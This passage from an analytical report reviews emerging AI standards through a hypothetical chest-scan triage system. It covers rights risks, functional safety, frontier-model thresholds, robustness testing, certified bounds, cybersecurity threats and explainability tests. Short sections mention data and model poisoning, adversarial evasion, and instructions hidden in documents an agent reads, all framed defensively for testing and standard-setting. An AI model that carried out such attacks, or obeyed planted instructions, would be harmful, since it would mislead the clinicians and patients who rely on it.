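Adding up harm can also hide discrimination. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 urgent patients belong to an ethnic minority and the system misses 4 percent of urgent scans in every group, or 40 in total. An update reduces the miss rate to 2 percent for the majority but raises it to 8 percent for the minority. Total misses fall to 26, so the update lowers expected harm, even though minority patients are now twice as likely to be missed as before and four times as likely as everyone else.

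Gasiola and colleagues think quantification can still help if providers rank severity instead of pricing it. In the severity-first method they suggest, the provider ranks how seriously a system interferes with rights and only then considers probability. The AI Act arguably works this way already, since it bans some practices however rarely they would cause harm. In the example, the provider would have to judge the gap between the groups before it could point to the lower total. But the method gives a great deal of power to whoever assigns the ranks. A provider that ranks the gap as "minor" can stop there, so somebody else should assign the ranks, perhaps a regulator working from court decisions.

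The draft's main guidance on rights is in Annex C. The annex covers how the protection of rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them, and it refers readers to other sources of law. It is only about five pages long and isn't binding either.

Some critics did not want the committee to do even this much. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) warned that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, asked legislators to confine the standards to technical matters. But the law requires providers to manage these risks, and if the standard left out that duty, each provider would have to interpret it alone. *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (July 2025), a response from the Brussels research group d.pia.lab,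 told the Commission that the notion of a risk to fundamental rights remained unclear and asked for guidelines. A non-binding annex seems a reasonable stopgap until the Commission or the courts provide something better, so long as nobody treats conformity as proof that a system respects people's rights.

### Functional safety and failure rates

Functional safety is about whether a protective function works when people need it. If the pressure in a boiler gets too high, for example, a switch should shut off the burner. IEC 61508, the general standard in this field, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates.

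| Level | Functions needed once a year or less: chance of failure when needed | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

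Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the protective function with the tolerable risk, which IEC 61508 leaves regulators, industries and companies to set. Once they have agreed on it, a supplier can use the bands to work out how reliable the switch has to be, and a buyer can check whether it meets that requirement.

If the chest-scan system's flags were a safety function of this kind, its 24 misses a year would be a failure rate of about 0.003 per hour. That is roughly 270 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. Yet in the example the system prevents most of the harm from delay. The bands are designed for functions that people depend on to prevent an accident, whereas the hospital uses the flags to improve a queue that was already imperfect.

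Failure rates work best for hardware, which wears out at rates that engineers can measure on thousands of identical parts. A trained model instead makes errors on particular kinds of input. The failure rate of a medical model therefore depends on which patients come in, and a rate measured in one hospital may be wrong for another.

Conventional software, like a trained model, doesn't wear out, and IEC 61508 deals with it mainly by prescribing how developers should specify, write and test it. That approach relies on a specification that developers can trace through the code. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a collapsed lung looks like in pixels, which is why the company trained a model. The software part of the standard's 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three higher safety integrity levels.

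Duplication, a standard way to make hardware safer, also helps less with AI models. If two switches each fail once in 50 uses and their failures are independent, both fail once in 2,500 uses. Two models that each miss 2 percent of urgent scans may have learned from similar scans and miss mostly the same patients, so that the pair still misses, say, 1.5 percent. Testing can't easily make up for this, because supporting a claimed miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would take some 300,000 urgent scans without a miss.

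The car industry has responded with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It builds on the industry's standards for faults and for functions that perform badly without a fault, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. A manufacturer starts from what must not happen to the vehicle and derives requirements for the AI component and its data. It then analyses why the component might give a wrong output, tests the component, monitors it on the road and combines the evidence in an assurance argument. The specification gives no universal failure rate for a trained model. The manufacturer can use numbers in its argument but has to justify them.

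SC 42's ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, still in draft in July 2026, is meant to cover AI in functional safety across industries, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It follows a 2024 Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how directly the safety function depends on it and by how far existing safety methods can handle the technology. Existing methods are enough for some technologies, others need extra measures, and for the rest no adequate measures are known.

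Engineers often put a conventional component around the model. In the chest-scan example, the two-hour rule moves an unread scan to the top whether or not the model was right about it. Because the rule is a simple timer, engineers can specify it fully, test it and give it a failure rate. The hospital can then rely on the timer to keep waits below the dangerous level and on the model to make them shorter. This works only when a simple component can limit the damage, which isn't the case for a car that has to recognise pedestrians before it can brake for them, for example.

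### General-purpose and frontier models

The developer of a general-purpose model can't start from a single intended purpose, as prEN 18228 does, because the same model might summarise scans, write software or answer questions about viruses. The EU therefore has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the harmonised standards now in preparation cover systems, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers models, and that "neither substitutes for the other".

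The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that summer, but the AI Office takes it into account when supervising developers. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, often called frontier models. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, apply safeguards and report to the AI Office. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

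For each of these four, the developer must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or holding back the model, and then reassess the risk. The Code therefore leaves the developer to set the limit, as prEN 18228 does.

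However, the Code provides for more outside scrutiny. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, and in many cases independent evaluators must also test the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had also begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Some of the Code's commitments would be hard to audit as written. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires them to provide adequate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". An auditor can check whether a named person owns a risk, but two auditors would struggle to agree on whether a culture is healthy. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret this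 commitment, and includes a detailed checklist for the part on responsibilities. A standard could be based on checklists like this one.

Several developers had written frameworks before the Code existed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar capability thresholds.

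These thresholds don't include a probability of disaster because, for some events, it cannot be measured. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of AI-assisted bioweapons. Nobody can count past cases to estimate how often they occur. A developer can test what its model is able to do, but the risk also depends on other factors. The chest-scan example needed two more numbers to get from a missed scan to a harmed patient. A frontier developer needs similar numbers, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and how many would get past its safeguards, and has to guess most of them.

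How uncertainty is handled therefore has a large effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Like the cautious estimate of the miss rate, this decision treated uncertainty as a reason to protect the public. But a company policy offers less security than a standard because the company can rewrite it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy also allows the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

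Work on formal standards for frontier models has barely begun. The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, which would give developers a presumption of conformity, but the current request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems instead. SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI is still in draft. NIST has drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models. Its November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, the amount a system adds to what people can do, is directly relevant to the companies' thresholds.

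Uplift is a good place for standards to start because developers already use the idea but have no agreed way to measure it. Suppose a laboratory gives 100 people a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon, and lets half of them use the model. If 12 of the 50 with the model succeed and 5 of the 50 without it, the uplift is 14 percentage points. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 28 points. From this same result, one developer could report no significant uplift and another could report that it could not rule out a large one. A standard could fix the task, the number of participants and which end of the interval to judge the model by, even before anyone agrees on how much uplift is too much.

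## Robustness: testing performance under change and attack

The miss rates in the safety example hold for scans like those in the test set. They may not hold if the hospital replaces its scanners, its patient population changes or an intruder gets into its image archive. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview part of the 24029 series on neural networks, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No laboratory can test every circumstance, so a standard based on this definition has to list the ones it covers.

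*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) asks what has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. For the chest-scan system, the miss rate is the main thing that has to stay stable. The changes could be natural variation in the images, a shift in the patients or the setting, or a deliberate attack. The table sketches a test for each kind of change, with invented limits.

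| Kind of change | What the test varies | By how much | Metric | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Tilt and brightness of the image | Up to 5 degrees and 10 percent | Share of flagged urgent scans that lose their flag | No more than 1 percent |
| Shift in patients or setting | Scanner model | From the old model to the new one | Miss rate on each model | Rises by no more than 2 points and stays below 5 percent |
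| Deliberate attack | Image file, altered to cause a miss | No pixel by more than 4 of 255 grey levels | Miss rate under a listed set of attacks | No more than 10 percent |

### Natural variation

Two images of the same patient are never identical. ISO/IEC 24029-2 notes that patients shift position, lighting varies and image processing adds noise. A laboratory can imitate such changes by tilting or brightening existing scans in software. The altered scans don't need new labels, because a collapsed lung is just as urgent in a tilted scan. The laboratory only has to count the scans that the system no longer flags as urgent.

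The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods, requires testing each change separately where possible, and then testing meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because some changes share a cause. For example, a scan of a patient too ill to stand may be both tilted and underexposed, and that patient is also more likely to need an urgent reading.

### A shift in patients or setting

Software can't easily imitate a new scanner, which may differ from the old one in ways nobody has listed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a reason to distrust artificial substitutes. It compares image models on data sets with deliberately constructed shifts and on data sets with real-world ones. Pretraining a model called ResNet-18 on other data raised its score by 19 points on the constructed shifts but only 8 on the real ones.

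The laboratory therefore needs real scans from the new machine. Suppose the system misses 15 of 500 urgent scans from the old scanner and 30 of 500 from the new one. The miss rate rises from 3 to 6 percent, so the system fails both criteria in the table. Under the performance-drop method in draft 24029-3, the provider sets a limit only on the difference. Without a second limit on the miss rate itself, a system that missed 20 percent on the old scanner and 21 percent on the new one would pass.

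The scanner may not be the cause of the difference in performance. If the hospital put the new scanner in intensive care, the system may be doing worse because the patients are sicker. The draft requires the two sets of scans to differ mainly in the property under test. The best way to do this would be to scan every patient on both machines, but that would expose them to extra radiation for no medical benefit. The laboratory would probably have to match patients by age, ward and condition instead.

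The miss rate can also rise when neither the scanner nor the model has changed. Suppose the system misses 2 percent of urgent scans of men and 6 percent of urgent scans of women. With equal numbers of each, it misses 4 percent overall. In a hospital where 80 percent of urgent patients are women, it misses 5.2 percent, which exceeds the 5 percent limit. A hospital could do this calculation before buying the system if a standard required separate results for each group.

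Tamponi and colleagues describe a study of this kind of shift, in which researchers trained a model to detect tuberculosis using chest scans from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other Shenzhen scans and on an American data set. The American set came from a different country and different patients, and its labels recorded features associated with tuberculosis rather than confirmed cases. Because all three changed at once, the study could show that performance changed, but not why.

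Its metric, AUROC, would also suit the chest-scan system badly. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but fewer urgent scans would score high enough to be flagged. A standard for this product should measure how many urgent scans the system misses at the flagging threshold hospitals use.

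### Deliberate attack

An attacker looks for a small change that makes the model fail, so a model can withstand thousands of random changes and still be easy to fool. A model may also do well on a test only because the tester's attack was weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that researchers later used stronger attacks to break many defences that had looked sound.

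A standard therefore has to specify which attacks to run, what the attacker knows about the model and how much computing power the attacker can use. It should also let laboratories add stronger attacks without a new vote, since a fixed list would go out of date, much as coding benchmarks have.

Different products may need different attack tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare the tuberculosis study with one on kidney cancer, in which researchers ran six attacks at three strengths each on a model that reads tissue images. Both studies concern medical images and similar types of model, but neither test would have found the weakness that the other was designed to find. How much attack testing is worthwhile for the chest-scan system depends on who can alter an image between the scanner and the model.

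### The formal definition

Mathematicians and engineers usually define robustness around a single input. A model F is locally robust at an input x if its output stays the same for every input within a distance ε (epsilon) of x:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for distance, which can be measured in different ways. One common choice is the largest change to any single pixel, which the attack test in the table limits. Another is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

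A global definition of robustness covers all inputs at once, but it has to let the model decline to answer. Otherwise, no system that flags some scans and not others could meet it, because two nearly identical scans on either side of the point where the system's answer changes would get different answers. The version in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) requires the same answer for any two inputs within ε of each other, unless the model declines to answer for at least one of them.

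Neither definition requires the system's answers to be correct. A system that marked every scan "not urgent" would meet both at any distance, so a standard must also require accuracy.

### Three methods in the ISO/IEC 24029 series

The overview in 24029-1 sorts test methods into statistical, formal and empirical. It is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in December 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

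Statistical methods measure performance on a data set and compare it with a target, such as missing fewer than 5 percent of tilted urgent scans. Formal methods use mathematical proof, for example to establish whether any tilt of up to 5 degrees can remove the flag from a particular scan. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement. A hospital might run the system beside its old queue for a month after installing the new scanner and have radiologists review the differences. Another hospital might get a different result because judgement is involved, but the trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a data set. The overview recommends combining methods because each covers only part of robustness.

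A formal method returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A counterexample gives the engineer a scan on which the system fails. But a local proof covers only variations of one scan, so proving the property for 500 test scans doesn't guarantee that it holds for the next patient's scan. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes most formal methods as workable only on models much smaller than those in practical use.

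Draft 24029-3 would give auditors more to check. The provider must document the intended domain (the range of inputs the system is meant to handle), name the changes the system should withstand, and set and justify the thresholds before the assessment. If the model is moved to hardware that calculates with fewer digits, the provider must account for the effect. Once the system is in use, the provider must regularly collect new data and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. However, the provider chooses the thresholds, as in the risk management draft.

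The draft is weakest on attacks. It covers them in one short paragraph, which names a few techniques and says testers "can" measure the share of inputs a model gets wrong when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. Because this is optional, a provider could run one weak attack, meet its own threshold and report a good result. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and in June the catalogue still listed it as under development.

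### Working out a certified bound

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee for models that are too large for most formal methods. Cohen and colleagues use it to turn any classifier, such as the chest-scan model, into a new one. The laboratory makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The new classifier gives the most common answer.

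If most noisy copies get the answer "urgent", a small change to the original scan can't shift the vote by much, because the noise drowns it out. With two possible answers, the classifier's answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than this radius, measured as Euclidean distance:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the model gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9:

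0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst model that would still answer "urgent" on 90 percent of the noisy copies. That model divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its probability of answering "urgent" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). A change of 0.3 lowers it to about 75 percent, and a change of 0.64 to 50 percent, where the vote is tied. Any other model that meets the 90 percent condition does at least as well.

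The laboratory can't know p exactly, so it uses a cautious estimate. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer "urgent", it can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.9. Testing 10,000 copies of each of the 1,500 scans in the earlier test clause would take 15 million runs of the model.

### Why the bound says little about a new hospital

A radius of 0.64 permits large changes to a few pixels or tiny changes to many. It would allow an attacker to change one pixel by 163 of 255 grey levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each. But if a scan has a million pixels and the new scanner makes every one of them a single grey level brighter, the distance is:

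√1,000,000 × 1/255 ≈ 3.9

That is six times the certified radius, for a difference that a radiologist would not see. The system might well give the same answer, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Scans of two different patients are much further apart, at a distance of about 100 if their pixels differ by a typical 10 percent of the full range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for extending robustness research from small, bounded changes to natural ones, such as lighting, weather and camera defects, which may have no obvious limit on size.

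A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues stress that it measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so a scan with a missed collapsed lung can have a large certified radius around the answer "not urgent", as can an image that an attacker has already altered. They warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other security measures, and that showing certificates to outsiders could help an attacker decide where to look. A laboratory should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the system gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

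Certificates are still useful when an attacker can make only changes within the certified distance, such as slight changes to an image file. A certificate is then better evidence than a list of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A hospital that wants to know whether the system will work on its patients needs different evidence.

### The cost in accuracy

More noise gives a larger radius but hides details that the model uses to classify images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent when the noise level σ was 0.25, 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1.0. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, meaning the share of images classified correctly with a certificate at least that large, was 19 percent. Seven years later, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness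 via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8 percent at the same radius, with little loss of ordinary accuracy from the added noise.

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, adds attacked examples to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture. Individual results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 levels, the robust models classified 46.7 percent of images correctly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average loss on unaltered images was 14 points where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly.

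There is a theoretical reason to expect that making a model robust will reduce its accuracy somewhat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem about cases in which a model reaches high accuracy by combining many faint clues. An attacker can reverse all of these clues with small changes to the input, so a robust model has to rely on fewer, stronger clues instead. For instance, a chest-scan model might have to ignore faint textures and rely on the visible edge of the lung. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that chest scans are one of them.

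By contrast, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that achieves higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of small images, "without compromising the clean accuracy". But the comparison is with other certified models, which may already have lost clean accuracy. Bunzel criticises the field for comparing certified models only with each other and asks researchers to report the gap to an ordinary model as well. A standard could require providers to report this gap too.

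Robust training may justify some loss of ordinary accuracy in some products but not in others. If it raised the chest-scan system's miss rate by 2 percentage points, a hospital with 1,200 urgent scans a year would miss 24 more patients annually, in exchange for protection against an attack that might never happen. Restricting who can alter image files may protect patients better. A robustness standard that required resistance to attack without also requiring a check of ordinary accuracy could therefore make a product less safe.

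### Language models and agents

Distances between images are easy to calculate, even if they don't always mean much, but text has no obvious equivalent. Deleting "no" from "no collapsed lung" reverses the meaning, while a whole report can be rewritten without changing what it means. A limit of one changed word would allow the deletion and exclude the rewrite. Researchers have defined a safe radius for text classifiers using word substitutions, but that covers only one way of rephrasing text. ISO/IEC 24029-2 also notes that the number of valid English sentences is infinite, so testers have to restrict the set in some other way, such as by sentence length.

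Smoothing depends on counting votes for a small number of answers. A language model may word its answer differently on every run, so someone must first decide which answers count as the same. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* calls smoothing a classification technique and notes that it typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples, which would require a lot of computation with a large language model.

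Agents are even harder to test because one action affects the next. Suppose a hospital replaces the flagging system with an agent that reads referral letters, looks up earlier scans and rearranges the queue itself. Testers need to know whether any series of steps could leave an urgent patient at the bottom of the queue. Draft 24029-3 calls this reachability and warns that sampling can miss the series that leads to failure. It advises using statistical methods only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, which rules those methods out for most agents that write free text.

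There is also no agreed list of attacks. A tester could put misleading instructions in the user's request or hide them in a document that the agent reads, and could word them in endless ways. Evaluators commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim, but the figure depends on what they count. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns a system that uses a language model to detect network intruders, counts only cases that the system gets right without an attack. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and an attack turns 80 of those into errors. The attack success rate is 10 percent, which suggests 90 percent robustness, but the system gets only 72 percent of all cases right under attack.

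The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so one evaluator could report 1 percent and another 63 percent for the same system. Until there is an agreed distance, a standard could require evaluators to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and number of attempts, and which cases they counted. That would make results easier to compare, but they would not guarantee that a system can resist attack.

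### Where robustness sits in the European drafts

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no metrics or thresholds. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, whereas the Act deals with attacks mainly under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to connect the legal terms with the technical ones.

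JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listed them as Part 2 of prEN 18229. The committee then divided the series again, and Part 2 became transparency. For a time, DIN listed Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness" with a summary about transparency. According to DIN, accuracy became a separate project, Part 4, on 4 August 2026.

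Robustness now has its own project too, which DIN lists as Part 5, prEN 18229-5. It also began on 4 August 2026 and belongs to the same working group as Part 4. DIN's entry showed no draft as of late August. References to the old number, prEN 18229-2, can mislead because that part is now about transparency. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, interim advice from Spain's AI agency, directs readers to it.

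A shortage of experts probably contributed to the delay. In StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the working group appealed "urgently" for specialists in both subjects. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission also linked delays in AI standards largely to a lack of technical expertise. Splitting the part lets the committee finish accuracy first, although the shortage remains. That order makes sense because a test for a drop in performance needs an agreed measure of performance.

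There is little time left for Part 5, and the committee still needs a draft. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its public enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the enquiry on Part 5 would have to open by mid-December 2026 for the standard to take effect before the first high-risk duties apply in early December 2027. A successful enquiry and the October 2025 shortcut could save some time.

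Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a horizontal standard can be specific enough. Like Bisconti and Galisai, they would leave the detail to sectoral standards, which would list the relevant changes for each use. For chest scans, the standard might list scanner models, patient positions and common image faults. They also propose a repository of test methods that the standards bodies would update as the field develops. The repository would help with tests that quickly become outdated, but it couldn't easily contain requirements, because a harmonised standard that made the repository's changing contents binding would have the same problem as one with undated references.

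### What the cybersecurity draft asks for

Attacks fall mainly under prEN 18282. JTC 21 sent out a draft, dated May 2026, for public enquiry. The version published by iTeh Standards covers only weaknesses specific to AI. Ordinary security standards still apply to passwords, networks and the hospital's image archive, although these may be easier to attack than the model.

The provider starts by describing the system's circumstances and the assets it needs to protect. It identifies weaknesses and threats, judges which risks are relevant and chooses measures against them. The draft groups the threats as follows:

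| Threat | What it could mean for the chest-scan system |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Somebody tampers with the scans or labels used for training |
| Model poisoning | A ready-made component used in training contains a hidden fault |
| Model evasion | Somebody alters a scan so that the system gives the wrong answer |
| Confidentiality attack | Somebody uses the outputs to learn about patients in the training data |
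| Model flaws | Somebody exploits a weakness in the model itself |

For each of these threats, the draft goes beyond robustness testing, with clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving an attack, and on limiting its consequences. Even if the company can't stop every altered scan from fooling the model, it can look for signs of tampering, and the hospital can move the affected scans to the top of the queue. A separate clause covers threats to generative AI, and the definitions include harmful instructions in a user's input or hidden in other data.

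The testing part covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-teaming, and specifies when testing is due during the system's life. Its clauses on adversarial tests cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. Draft 24029-3 lacks clear requirements on these points, so a provider could use the two documents together.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with the red-teaming clause and the start of the documentation requirements, which leaves little room for limits on each kind of attack. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because defences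 change quickly and no method stops every attack. But it also means that two companies could conform with very different levels of protection, so a hospital should ask for the list of attacks tested, the results and the reasons for any substitution.

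## Explainability and interpretability: testing whether an explanation is true and useful

When the chest-scan system flags a scan, it shades the part of the image that supposedly most influenced its decision. The shading comes from a separate calculation, which can be wrong even when the flag is right. The people who look at the shading would use it to decide different things, so no single test can show that it works for all of them.

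| Who uses the explanation | What they have to decide | A test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Whether to trust the flag and open the scan now | Radiologists work with and without the shading, on scans that include the system's mistakes |
| Patient whose scan waited | Whether to ask for a review | Patients say in their own words what happened and what they could challenge |
| Auditor | Whether the model relies on something it shouldn't | Testers remove what the explanation names and measure how the output changes |
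| Developer | What to repair | Engineers look for a fault that testers have planted |

Most of these tests measure whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model used, or useful, meaning people decide better with it than without it. The auditor and the developer need faithfulness because they are judging or changing the model. The radiologist is treating a patient and could do well with an unfaithful explanation, such as an outline of the collapsed lung drawn by a second program that has no information about how the first one reached its answer.

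### What the existing documents ask for

The ISO/IEC specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes methods and leaves the choice to the organisation, so a product can't fail it. BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a practical framework for explaining decisions to people such as clinicians and financial advisers.

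The definitions may be more useful to a committee than the guidance. The ISO/IEC final draft counts both rationales and justifications as explanations. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification identifies causes that would be enough to reach that decision, "without assumption" about what the system used. If the chest-scan model flags a scan because of a drainage tube, "the lung has collapsed" is a good justification but a false rationale. A company could call its product explainable while showing radiologists reasons that the model never used, so a clause meant to ensure faithfulness has to require a rationale.

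The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's decisions. This is weaker than faithfulness. The rule "flag any scan with a visible lung edge" might match 97 percent of the model's decisions because most of those patients also have tubes. But it would fail to match them for the patients a hospital cares about most, those with collapsed lungs who haven't yet been treated.

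ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sets out the kinds of information that different people may need about a system. It helps a buyer notice missing information, but its scope doesn't include testing whether an explanation is true. Two German documents are similar. DIN SPEC 92001-3 (2023), a guide to explainability, describes itself as "not a requirements specification". DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) provides questions for working out requirements, such as what information goes to whom and at which stage, and applies them to a skin-diagnosis app. Answering the questions gives an organisation a list of requirements, but it must set the pass marks itself.

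NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest to separating whether an explanation is true from whether it is useful. Under its principles, a system gives reasons for its outputs, its users can understand those reasons, the reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system operates only within the limits it was designed for. The second and third principles are separate because a reason can be easy to understand and false. NIST attached no thresholds to the principles, so a product can't fail them either.

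IEEE 7001-2021 contains requirements that a product can fail. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, written information such as a manual is enough for level 1. At level 3 the system can explain on request what it has just done, and at level 4 it can explain what it would do in a given situation. If a hospital asks for level 3, a product without that function fails. IEEE's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but the levels mainly describe what kind of explanation the user gets, so a system that can explain itself on request may still need a separate test of whether its explanations are true.

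The European drafts will matter most, because following them may give a presumption of conformity. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineers' association VDE, lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's capabilities, limitations and oversight measures. Terminology is still a problem. VDE uses a definition of transparency from an older ISO/IEC report, "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used", but ISO/IEC now defines it as giving the relevant people appropriate information. A company that published millions of model parameters would do well under the older definition, but could still fail to help a radiologist understand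 the system.

Part 2 of prEN 18229 covers transparency and Part 3 covers human oversight. According to summaries from StandICT.eu and DIN, both parts contain requirements as well as guidance, so a product will be able to fail them once they are final. The German comment period for Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. In November, VDE still described Part 2 as a draft.

The table of contents of Part 3, published by DIN, lists clauses on helping people interpret outputs, on training material, and on functions to disregard, override or reverse what the system does. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That clause is at most about half a page long. It can require a provider to run a test, but it has little room to specify how many people to recruit, which cases to show them or what result is good enough.

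### Testing faithfulness

In a deletion test, testers remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. They then compare this fall with the fall from removing the same amount of input at random.

Suppose the chest-scan system gives each scan a score from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5. One scan scores 0.90. The testers divide it into 100 squares and blank out the ten that the shading marks as most important, and the score drops to 0.40. When they blank out ten random squares instead, the score drops only to 0.82, averaged over many draws. The ten marked squares therefore affect the score much more than random squares do. If blanking them out had also lowered the score only to about 0.82, the shading would have been no more informative about this scan than a random choice of squares.

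A scan with ten blank squares looks unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall just because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by also removing the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retraining the model. Several popular methods then did no better than choosing pixels at random. But an auditor wants to know about the model on sale, and retraining produces a different model, which can learn to use whatever pixels are left.

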